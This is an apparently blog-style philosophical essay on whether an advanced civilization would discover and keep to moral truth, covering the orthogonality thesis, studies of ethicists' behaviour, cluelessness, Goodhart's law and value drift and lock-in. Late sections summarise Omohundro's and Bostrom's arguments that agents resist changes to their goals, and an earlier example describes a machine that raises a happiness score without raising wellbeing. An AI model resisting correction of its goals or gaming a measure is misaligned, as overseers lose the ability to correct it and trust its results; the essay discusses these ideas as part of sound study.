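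The orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether some moral claims are true. If externalism is correct, the paperclip maker can know that its factories cause terrible suffering, and that this is bad, without being moved to stop, just as a burglar can know that burglary is illegal and still break in. Bostrom pointed out that the thesis could be true even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, since an agent might be a superb planner but lack an ability that full understanding requires. This defence makes the thesis less of a threat to the hope, though, because it allows that an agent with the missing ability would be moved.

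Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, supports the thesis with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In theory, no other agent can beat it by more than a limited margin at reaching its goals. AIXI needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and its method is the same whichever function it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but some computable variants treat goals in the same way. Armstrong therefore writes that the thesis seems trivially true in the extreme theoretical case.

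This argument is convincing for planners. But AIXI never evaluates whether its goal is worth pursuing, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that evaluates its goal and finds it isn't worth pursuing.

The best objection to the thesis concerns that agent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that if moral realism is true, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were really rational, it would then pursue pleasure instead of making paperclips. He does not find the objection conclusive, and his confidence in the thesis is near 50%.

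Human examples give the objection some force. If a man who had spent ten years counting blades of grass saw one morning that this was pointless, we would expect him to lose interest. If he said "yes, it's worthless" and went back to counting, we would think that something had gone wrong with him. Parfit imagined someone who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. This man may have no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and his plans may be consistent, but he still seems irrational. If final goals can be irrational, a fully rational agent would not have irrational ones.

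The difficulty is that "fully rational" can mean two things. If it means, among other things, wanting what one judges to be worth wanting, then a fully rational paperclip maker would change its goal, but we need a reason to expect powerful agents to be fully rational. Roskies made a similar complaint about Smith, that if practical rationality just consists in wanting to do what one judges best, it is trivial that practically rational people are motivated by their moral judgements. If "rational" only means consistent and effective, the agent has no reason to change, because it can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them, which is bad by its present goal.

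Smith has spent much of his career trying to show that reasoning can criticise even the things we want for their own sake. In *The Moral Problem* he argued that ideal reasoners would all end up wanting the same things for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that this argument failed. He describes two fictional philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds he finds satisfying, and works out a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon comes to hold that morality rests on principles people could agree on. We could not say which of them reasoned from bad premises without already knowing what is worth desiring, which is what their reasoning was supposed to establish.

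Smith now starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard, as a parasite is good *as a parasite* to the extent that it succeeds in living off its host. Smith thinks agents have one too, because an agent is something that forms beliefs and acts to satisfy its desires, and that moral requirements on every reflective agent follow from this standard. If he is right, the paperclip maker is a defective agent, but a badly defective agent could still build starships. Smith counts great white sharks as agents, though far below the ideal, and he accepts that especially perverse agents can be moved by considerations they know count against what they are doing.

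The orthogonality thesis therefore seems correct as a claim about what is possible, at least in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". (Wei Dai suggested that civilizations can't become powerful unless philosophy moves them, but Buhler pointed out to him that this would require the thesis to be almost completely false.) But the thesis leaves open how often intelligent beings ignore what they know about value, and humans are the only intelligent beings anyone has been able to study.

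### Ethics professors and their students

If recognising moral truths strongly motivated people, one might expect ethics professors to behave unusually well. To test this, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects in the United States for "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014). They asked what the professors thought and did about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity and replying to students' emails. They also measured some of the behaviour directly. Ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both of the other groups on any of the eight matters.

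Their results on meat are the most relevant here because the groups' opinions differed so much. 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other subjects. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the differences between the three groups on this question were not statistically significant.

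Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. The exception was meat, as the German-speaking ethicists both held stricter views about eating it and reported eating less. On some other issues, the philosophers' views were more lenient than their colleagues'.

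These surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied chemistry. Perhaps ethics attracts people who find it hard to be good. The professors may also have felt some motivation that was too weak to change what they ate, which internalists would consider normal. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. If he is right, someone who learns that everybody is doing something terrible may conclude that she is no worse than the rest. This tendency would be a serious obstacle in a civilization where everyone discovers the same unwelcome truth at once, though it could also speed up a change that enough people had already begun.

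A later experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect. In "Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

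The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who had studied meat ethics, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among the others it stayed at 52%. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers and detected no effect, but few students used them.

A single class seems to have changed what some students bought, but it isn't clear why. The argument may have persuaded them, the video may have disgusted them, or they may have cared what their classmates thought. Most of the meat group's meal purchases after the class were unaffected, and giving up a burger is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a forest. I wouldn't read much into the exact size of the effect, but it is some evidence that moral arguments can change what people do, though the surveys of professors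 suggest that they don't reliably change it a lot.

### Would abundance make it easy?

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the argument that doing good will become much easier for people who already have everything they want. They expect that those who decide how a technologically advanced society develops could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Most people's selfish wants fade as they satisfy them, since a tenth house adds less than a first. The wish to do good may fade much more slowly, because there is always somebody else to help.

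Internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgement will motivate people a little, but in a rich enough civilization that might be enough for people to give away most of their money. Suppose that a woman spends $100,000 a year on herself and values another dollar for herself 1,000 times as much as another dollar for doing good. Each time her spending on herself doubles, the value to her of a further dollar for herself halves, while the value to her of a dollar for doing good stays constant. Once she spends $100 million a year on herself, she values the two equally, and she will use any further money to do good. If she becomes a million times richer and has $100 billion a year, she will give away 99.9% of it.

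But the result holds only if all her selfish wants fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want ever more shrines to herself. She might also want more galaxy-sized works of art than her rival has. If the woman has a constant desire for galaxies that is even slightly stronger than her desire to do good, she will spend all her spare money on galaxies. The same is true of a constant desire to preserve forests or spread a religion, so even money spent unselfishly may not go towards what is actually good.

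Rich people today do not give away most of their money. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. If that wealth earns a real return of 5%, it produces $800 billion a year. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or some 6% of this income. Among people in general, how rich someone is correlates very little with the share they give, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

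These figures are only weak evidence about much richer societies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. The 5% return is an assumption, and some billionaires plan to give their money away later or when they die. Many also keep their wealth in companies they want to control. But people with thousands of times the average income have already satisfied most ordinary wants, so the argument from abundance would lead us to expect more than 6%.

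Abundance also helps least when the moral truth requires giving up what people want to keep. The forest lovers may be rich enough to support trillions of happy minds elsewhere without noticing the loss, but they would still lose the forests if the moral truth required clearing them.

### Minds that are not human

Nobody knows how much of this applies to other species or to artificial agents. The professors and students in the studies had human wants, and the connection measured between their judgements and actions may be a product of human evolution. In *Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution*, Jussi Suikkanen suggests that our ancestors were better able to plan and cooperate when their judgements about what they ought to do could shape their motivations. He argues that this influence probably evolved to be direct, because a direct mechanism is more reliable.

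If that is right, other species that survive by planning and cooperating may have evolved something similar. Darwin's intelligent bees would then feel moved to do what they judged to be their duty, and might feel moved to spare their brothers if they became convinced that they should. But evolution would favour this responsiveness only as far as it was useful. Ancestors who readily gave up their own offspring because of a moral argument would have left few descendants, so evolved creatures may be most resistant to the moral truths that require the greatest sacrifices.

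An artificial agent need not have this connection. One reader of Buhler's post thought that the orthogonality thesis was almost certainly false of agents produced by natural selection but true of agents produced by Q-learning, a method that trains a program through rewards for its actions. The commenter gave no evidence for this, but how a mind came to exist may affect whether moral discoveries move it, and we can't use studies of humans to learn about a mind that came to exist in a very different way.

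Humans might not keep their present psychology either. With good enough technology, an ethicist who thinks she should stop eating meat but enjoys it too much could remove the enjoyment. A civilization could close much of the gap between judgement and action this way, if its people wanted to. But the forest lovers would have to agree to stop loving forests, and they might refuse for the same reason they refused to clear them.

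## What could go wrong when they try to carry it out?

Suppose the philosophers were right that only experience matters, and the forest lovers give in. Everyone now sincerely wants to act on this truth. They clear the land and build minds there, but the minds turn out to feel nothing. This is a practical error, not a normative error or a failure of will, because the builders would have acted rightly if they had known which minds can feel.

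It isn't always clear what counts as failing. Suppose a doctor gives a patient the drug that all the evidence favours, and a rare allergy kills him. She did the wrong thing if morality requires the best actual results, but the right thing if it requires the best results she could expect on her evidence. A civilization could likewise do everything morality requires in this second sense and still fill its part of the galaxy with things that have no value.

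### Choosing minds without knowing which can feel

Suppose the civilization has the resources for one more settlement. It could support one million biological people or run 100 million digital minds. If a person or digital mind can feel at all, its lifetime wellbeing is 100. The digital settlement also needs a billion simple programs to manage power and repairs, while the biological one needs hardly any. The civilization takes three theories of consciousness seriously, and the table gives the total wellbeing in each settlement, in millions:

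| Theory | Confidence | Biological | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living brains feel | 60% | 100 | 0 |
| Anything that processes information as a brain does also feels | 30% | 100 | 10,000 |
| The simple programs feel too, and they suffer | 10% | 100 | −20,000 |

The last figure assumes that each simple program has a lifetime wellbeing of −30. Their total wellbeing is then −30,000, which outweighs the digital minds' total of 10,000.

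The expected wellbeing of the digital settlement is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.1 × (−20,000) = 1,000, or ten times that of the biological one. A civilization that maximises expected wellbeing should therefore build it. But there is a 60% chance that nobody in the settlement will feel anything, and a 10% chance that it will contain enormous suffering.

A small change in confidence can also reverse the decision. If the civilization shifts five percentage points of confidence from the second theory to the third, the expected wellbeing of the digital settlement falls to −500, and the civilization should build the biological one instead. It is hard to see how anyone could justify their confidence in a theory of consciousness to within five points.

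### Consequences that nobody can foresee

A civilization that understood consciousness perfectly would still have to predict the consequences of its actions. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely unable to do this. He imagined a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. The bandit kills everyone except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

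Angie would not have been unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler. Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that Hitler's family tree has around 2^100 places for members of her generation. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many of the places. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably his ancestors.

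Lenman's target was consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), an ethics course handout, sets out his argument. If consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because we don't know its consequences over the rest of history. But we plainly can tell, so consequentialism is false. Joe Slater suggested in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026 that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance and deny that it counts against their theory. This may save consequentialism, but it doesn't support the hope that advanced civilizations would act on the moral truth, because a civilization could know and accept that truth and still do what it required only by luck.

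Other moral theories that give consequences any weight have a similar problem. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) mentions an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that even a duty not to cause serious harm could paralyse us, since almost anything we do might eventually cause serious harm.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that the effects of an act do not fade with time. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays other people, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of Greaves helping the old lady. The good and bad effects won't neatly cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects tends to move further from zero as their number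 grows. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

Greaves thinks we can still make sensible decisions. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her might do the same through an exactly parallel series of events. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out when we compare expected values. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

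Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, we could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or list ten colours and give it one tenth. Greaves replies that this only refutes an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors rely on a restricted version when they interpret medical trials, and the two stories about the dictator match each other, unlike "red" and "not red". Her reply seems right, although nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies.

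Shiller argues that effects do fade if the world is full of genuinely random events. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to which card you draw after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth possible without greatly changing the chance that somebody like him would come to power. Shiller's argument fails if the universe is deterministic, but Greaves's defence of ordinary decisions doesn't depend on it.

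Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, both because they may have children of their own and because people may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out the way the stories about the dictator do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction and argues that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

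The choice between biological and digital minds has the same structure. The civilization has some reason to believe each theory of consciousness but no agreed way to weigh those reasons. Greaves suggests that someone in this position might be rationally required to use a set of probabilities instead of just one. The digital settlement is better under some probabilities in the set, and the biological one is better under others.

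Greaves considers three rules for what one may do in such cases. Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities one takes seriously, so the civilization may build either settlement. Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of those sets, so the civilization may build neither. Under the third rule, which she finds the most promising, it is indeterminate whether building either one is permissible. If the restrictive rule is part of the moral truth, the civilization cannot do what morality requires. If the liberal rule is, the civilization will do what morality requires whichever settlement it builds, even if it fills a planet with suffering.

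Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine can all involve complex cluelessness, and most people learn to live with it. A civilization could do the same, though the stakes would be much higher than in one person's choice of career.

Friederich thinks the problem is manageable where people can check possible side effects one at a time. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, examined whether bednets were making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distorting local markets for nets, creating unfairness within communities, or drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

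Friederich is less hopeful about plans to shape the distant future, because they usually have no track record to check. For example, research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might help limit global warming, but the research, or even a small trial, might also make governments less eager to reduce emissions. Cutting nuclear stockpiles might make war more likely by making a first strike more attractive. He adds that further evidence or reflection can reverse a judgement about what to do. An old civilization would have more history than we do, perhaps including records from thousands of settlements, but it could learn little from them about a plan unlike any it had tried before.

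*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, develops ways for decision makers to set aside the consequences they are clueless about. This could help a civilization decide what to do, but those consequences could still happen.

### Handing the aim to others

The government of a few hundred star systems would have to leave most of the work of running them to officials, machines and later generations, and it would need some way to tell how well they were doing. Since it can't measure experience directly, suppose it judges each settlement by how happy the inhabitants say they are.

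Each settlement has 100 units of effort. A unit spent on improving people's lives adds one point to their wellbeing and one point to the settlement's happiness score. A unit spent on influencing how they answer adds half a point to the score and nothing to their wellbeing. A settlement that wants the highest score will spend everything on improving lives. Then engineers learn to build minds with a strong tendency to report bliss, and a unit spent on those adds five points to the score. A settlement that wants the highest score will now spend all its effort on these minds, which gets it 500 points and produces no wellbeing.

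The score had been a perfect guide until then, so its record gave no warning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target. An official who cared about wellbeing would stop if she noticed what was happening, but a machine designed only to raise the score would have no reason to.

Errors can occur even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose the civilization tests a million designs for minds and builds the one that scores highest. Each score is the design's true value plus an independent measurement error, so the winner probably has an unusually large error in its favour. If value and error follow the same bell curve centred on zero, about half of the winning score will be error on average, and the civilization still gets something good. But if very large errors are much more common than a bell curve implies, nearly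 all of the winning score may be error.

Anthis gives similar reasons for doubting that good intentions will produce a good future. Corporations and governments develop their own incentives, and many people who committed atrocities claimed to mean well. He also suggests that small mismatches between what people intend and what is valuable could become extremely large when powerful technology carries out the intention. He calls factory farming arguably unintentional, though he notes that people could end it and choose not to. These cases are only weak evidence about a civilization that accepted the moral truth, because many of the people involved had mistaken moral views.

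### When everyone agrees

People can also produce a bad outcome together even when they all accept and understand the same moral truth. Suppose a hundred settlements all want to maximize total wellbeing. They could eradicate a disease that affects all of them, but only if every settlement contributes. Each settlement loses 1 unit of wellbeing by contributing, and eradicating the disease adds 1,000 units in total. If they all contribute, total wellbeing rises by 900 units. If even one holds back, the others lose wellbeing for nothing.

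Each settlement cares about everyone's wellbeing equally, so none is tempted to enjoy the benefit while others contribute, as people are in most problems of this kind. But a settlement that expects even one other to hold back should hold back too, since its contribution would be wasted. If they all expect this, nobody contributes and the disease remains. The outcome is 900 units worse than it could have been, even though each settlement did the best it could given what the others did.

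Neighbours could solve this by talking. Two settlements a hundred light years apart would wait two hundred years for a reply, but they could still rely on an agreement made before they separated. So the problem is easier to prevent than most of the others, at least while the settlements share values and do not have to compete with groups that have different values.

### Better knowledge and second chances

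An advanced civilization would know far more than we do, and it could correct its mistakes. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with superintelligent advisers should have much more accurate factual beliefs and make far fewer obvious reasoning errors. They point out that aircraft are common because people kept trying to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. A civilization that knew what it was aiming for might reach a very good future in the same way.

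This is a good reply to many of the problems above. A civilization could simulate its plans, replace a happiness score that had stopped working, and learn from earlier settlements. In the example with the three theories of consciousness, it would also gain a lot by finding out which theory is true before building anything. It would then build the digital settlement only if the second theory was true. Its expected wellbeing, calculated before it finds out, would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 3,070, compared with 1,000 if it had to choose now.

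But some acts can't be undone, so a civilization couldn't try again as an aircraft designer can after a crash. Suppose any of a hundred settlements could release machines that copy themselves and spread through the galaxy, and nobody could recall them. Releasing them would be a disaster, and each settlement has a 95% chance of realising this. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one settlement releases the machines is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A binding rule requiring majority approval would make the disaster very unlikely, but the settlements would have to adopt it before any of them released the machines.

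Better instruments may not reveal which minds are conscious, either. If a digital mind processes information exactly as a human brain does, it will talk about its pains and pleasures in the same way whether or not it feels them. The first two theories predict the same words, so hearing them is no reason to favour either theory. Both also predict that if someone replaced her neurons, one by one, with chips that did exactly what the neurons did, she would report that nothing had changed. A philosophical argument might still settle the question, or one theory might explain human experience so well that people became willing to extend it to machines.

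The civilization could make the gamble safer without settling the question. For example, it could redesign the simple programs so that they wouldn't suffer even if they could feel. If the programs felt neither good nor bad, the digital settlement would be worth 10,000 on the third theory instead of −20,000, and its expected wellbeing would rise to 4,000. There would still be a 60% chance that nobody in the settlement could feel anything.

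## Would a civilization keep to the truth over very long times?

Even if the civilization correctly believes that only experience matters, and the minds it builds are as happy as it says, Buhler's seventh condition requires it to keep this up forever. It could fail without being outgrown by anyone with other values, because later generations could stop believing what their ancestors believed, or keep their ancestors' words but mean something else by them.

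### How values drift

People die, and those who replace them have somewhat different values. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), mention Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because Sandberg's figure doesn't measure how much successors' beliefs differ. But long lives alone would not keep values fixed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's values also change with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments.

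Founders can write their views down for later generations, but they can't write down everything. The Bible, for example, doesn't contain enough for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies. A charter explaining why only experience matters might not cover a mind that splits in two every evening and merges again by morning. Later generations would have to decide that case themselves, and they would teach their answer to their children.

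A civilization can also drift from the truth even if the wording of its charter never changes. Suppose the charter requires officials to support happy minds, and for convenience they count a mind as happy if it passes a certain test. Schools teach the test, and after a thousand years people think happiness means passing it. Nobody would then notice if the test stopped tracking how minds feel. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives a more encouraging example. The liberal values that the American founders put into the Constitution have lasted for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, though a million years is 4,000 times as long.

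People who can edit their own minds could drift much faster. Someone who builds minds might repeatedly make herself enjoy the work a little more, until she cares about building them and not about what they feel. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warns that an AI system that subtly changes its own goals might behave badly, by the standard of its original goals, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. People may be less careful. MacAskill suggests that a zealot might choose to become unshakeably certain of his religion, and that social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make themselves similarly certain of the prevailing morality.

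### Drift or progress?

Value drift is change for reasons other than better insight, but people who have drifted may well think that they have learned something.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking a mind that has been learning for a long time against a stored copy of its original self. It would be a warning sign if the mind's new views plainly contradicted what the original said, if the original heard a fair summary of those views and was confident that they broke a rule it never wanted broken, or if several copies of the original reached different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in different orders.

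Asking the original mind to judge later views tests loyalty to its own views, so the test is only as good as those views were. A Roman who heard a fair summary of modern opinion about slavery might be confident that his descendants were wrong. A better test is to change the order of the arguments and see whether the conclusion changes, since the order doesn't affect whether the arguments are good. But a mind could pass this test and still have a bias that all its copies share.

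The cause of a change also helps show whether it is drift. If settlers stopped asking what minds feel because counting minds was easier, they would have stopped whether or not feelings mattered, so this is drift. If they stopped because they thought they had found a flaw in the founders' argument, and they could still explain that argument in a way its supporters would accept, they have a better claim to have made progress. They might still have made an honest mistake, which is not drift but also loses the truth. It therefore makes sense to count both drift and honest mistakes when asking how long the truth would last.

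### A small risk in every century

If a civilization has a 1% chance of abandoning the truth each century, its chance of keeping to it for *n* centuries is 0.99^*n*. For 10,000 years this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a million years it is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. To have an even chance of keeping to the truth for a million years, the civilization would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 14,000 per century. For a billion years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century.

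The 1% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has observed a civilization that they knew held the moral truth, so we have no data from which to estimate the risk.

The calculation also assumes that we know the risk and that it never changes. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% per century and a 50% chance that it is zero. The chance of keeping to the truth for a million years is then about 50%, whereas using the average risk of 0.5% would give practically no chance. Or suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every century. The chance of never abandoning the truth is then about 98%, however long the civilization survives. So the long-run result depends more on whether the risk keeps falling than on whether it is small now.

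### Finding it again

A civilization that abandons the truth might rediscover it. Suppose that in each century it has a 1% chance of abandoning the truth if it holds it, and a 4% chance of returning to it if it doesn't. In the long run, it must leave the truth as often as it returns. If *h* is the proportion of the time that it holds the truth, then 0.01 × *h* = 0.04 × (1 − *h*), so *h* = 0.8, and it holds the truth 80% of the time.

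If the civilization starts with the truth, its chance of holding it after *n* centuries is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95^*n*. This is about 92% after a thousand years and 80% after ten thousand, and it stays there. That is far better than 2 in 10^44, but the civilization still almost certainly fails Buhler's condition, because it will lose the truth repeatedly. On average, it holds the truth for 10,000 years at a time and then goes without it for 2,500. How bad this is depends on what the civilization does while it lacks the truth and whether it can undo those actions afterwards.

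The result also depends heavily on the 4% chance of returning to the truth. If that chance is instead 0.01% per century, the civilization holds the truth only about 1% of the time. Even if a view is true, people will return to it only if they come across good reasons for it again and are moved by them.

A civilization is most likely to keep to a moral truth when every generation can find the evidence for itself. If Rawlette is right that people feel the badness of their own pain directly, a civilization that forgot this would have new evidence every time somebody burned a hand. But the claim that old forests have no value of their own rests on a long argument. To recover it, people might need the founders' records, the freedom to argue from them in public, and some wish to do what is right even when that means changing what they do. If the founders reached the truth only by luck, later generations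 that lost it would probably need luck to find it again.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes John Adams's 1787 warning that if America's new institutions began badly, only an accident could ever put them right. Adams was too pessimistic about at least one error. Americans abolished slavery less than 80 years later, although it took a civil war.

Some causes of drift also help people return to the truth. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, a civilization whose people stopped dying would become less likely to lose the truth and less likely to regain it. Suppose both chances fell to a tenth, so that it left at 0.1% and returned at 0.4%. It would still hold the truth 80% of the time in the long run, but it would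 gain or lose it less often.

### Could technology stop drift?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilization with AGI could keep almost any set of values fixed for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The founders could leave a mind that understood their values in detail, or perhaps copies of their own minds, instead of a text. When an unforeseen question came up, people could start the stored mind and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the Constitution.

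The civilization would also need error correction to keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies reduces the risk by a similar factor, so high reliability takes fairly few copies. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the civilization would have to keep them far apart.

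Even with perfect storage, a mind's goals could drift, because it has to learn about the world to do anything useful, and learning might change its goals. This would be easy to avoid if the goals were in a separate file that learning never touched, but humans seem to store their values as a mixture of many intuitions and habits of thought, and AGI might do the same. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting such systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among copies with different histories.

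Someone also has to enforce the values. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution by building an AGI with that goal and making sure that all police and military robots obeyed it. The power would reload the original AGI from time to time to check that later versions had not changed.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with stopping all economic and technological change. Over much longer periods, they think the most likely threat is meeting an alien civilization. They admit they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

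Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, also believed that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of that support, but its argument is about machines that nobody has built.

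A founder who has been in storage for a million years will not understand the question until somebody explains the world to her, and the explanation may influence her answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving different explanations to different copies of her and letting the copies discuss the case. This should reveal whether the answer depends on the explanation, but it doesn't settle what the civilization should do if the answer does.

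These methods might also be unethical. Finnveden and colleagues say that resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, although it might be harmless to some artificial minds. A civilization that cared only about experience would have to find out whether its guardians suffered. If they did, it might have to choose between harming them and risking drift.

Distance would not stop settlements in different star systems from staying alike if each expedition carried values that did not drift. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an online discussion of MacAskill's essay, argued that such settlements could not keep in touch well enough to avoid changing in different directions. This would be true of human colonies, but settlements with stable values would not need to keep in touch. A reader of *The trajectory of the future could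 soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. This objection is stronger, because Finnveden and colleagues make their case for an institution with no serious rivals.

### Would they want to stop it?

Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that agents have a reason to prevent their goals from changing. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now wants. Bostrom argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.

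They both allow exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others could trust its promises or believe its threats of retaliation. Even a civilization that held the truth could have reason to do this. Suppose its neighbours would make peace only with people who truly valued old forests. If peace would prevent enough suffering, the civilization might do best, by its own standards, to start valuing forests for their own sake. Bostrom also notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. Someone may decide to have a child whom she does not yet particularly value, knowing that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

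A more serious limit on the argument is that a civilization is not one agent. Founders have a reason to protect their own goals, but so do their great-grandchildren, who may want something different. Omohundro, in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), says that agents will be more certain of their own commitment to their goals than of anyone else's, which might make founders reluctant to hand over power. But once they do, settlers who care only about the number of minds will guard that goal just as carefully. The desire to preserve goals therefore makes a civilization less likely to abandon the moral truth, but also less likely to return to it afterward.

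Whether a civilization keeps to the truth also depends on its goal. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to protect that wish, but not their current opinion about what is right. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, and he expects agents to revise their other aims as they learn more. These people could discover that they were wrong about the forests and change course, but they could also abandon a true view because of a clever but bad argument. People who simply want there to be happy minds would ignore both good and bad arguments about what is right.

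### Whichever comes first

The methods that would preserve a true moral view would preserve a false one just as reliably. Whether a charter is correct or mistaken, keeping three copies protects its text from errors equally well, and a robot can enforce it. If a civilization stops drift completely, it keeps whatever view it had at the time, true or false. So whether it keeps to the truth depends on whether it finds the truth before it locks in its values.

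MacAskill thinks lock-in could come early, perhaps within decades of the first AGI. It could happen if rulers stopped dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It could also happen if people designed their successors. A dictator who could choose what citizens wanted would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him. Even without a dictator, people who could choose their children's values might entrench the morality of their own time.

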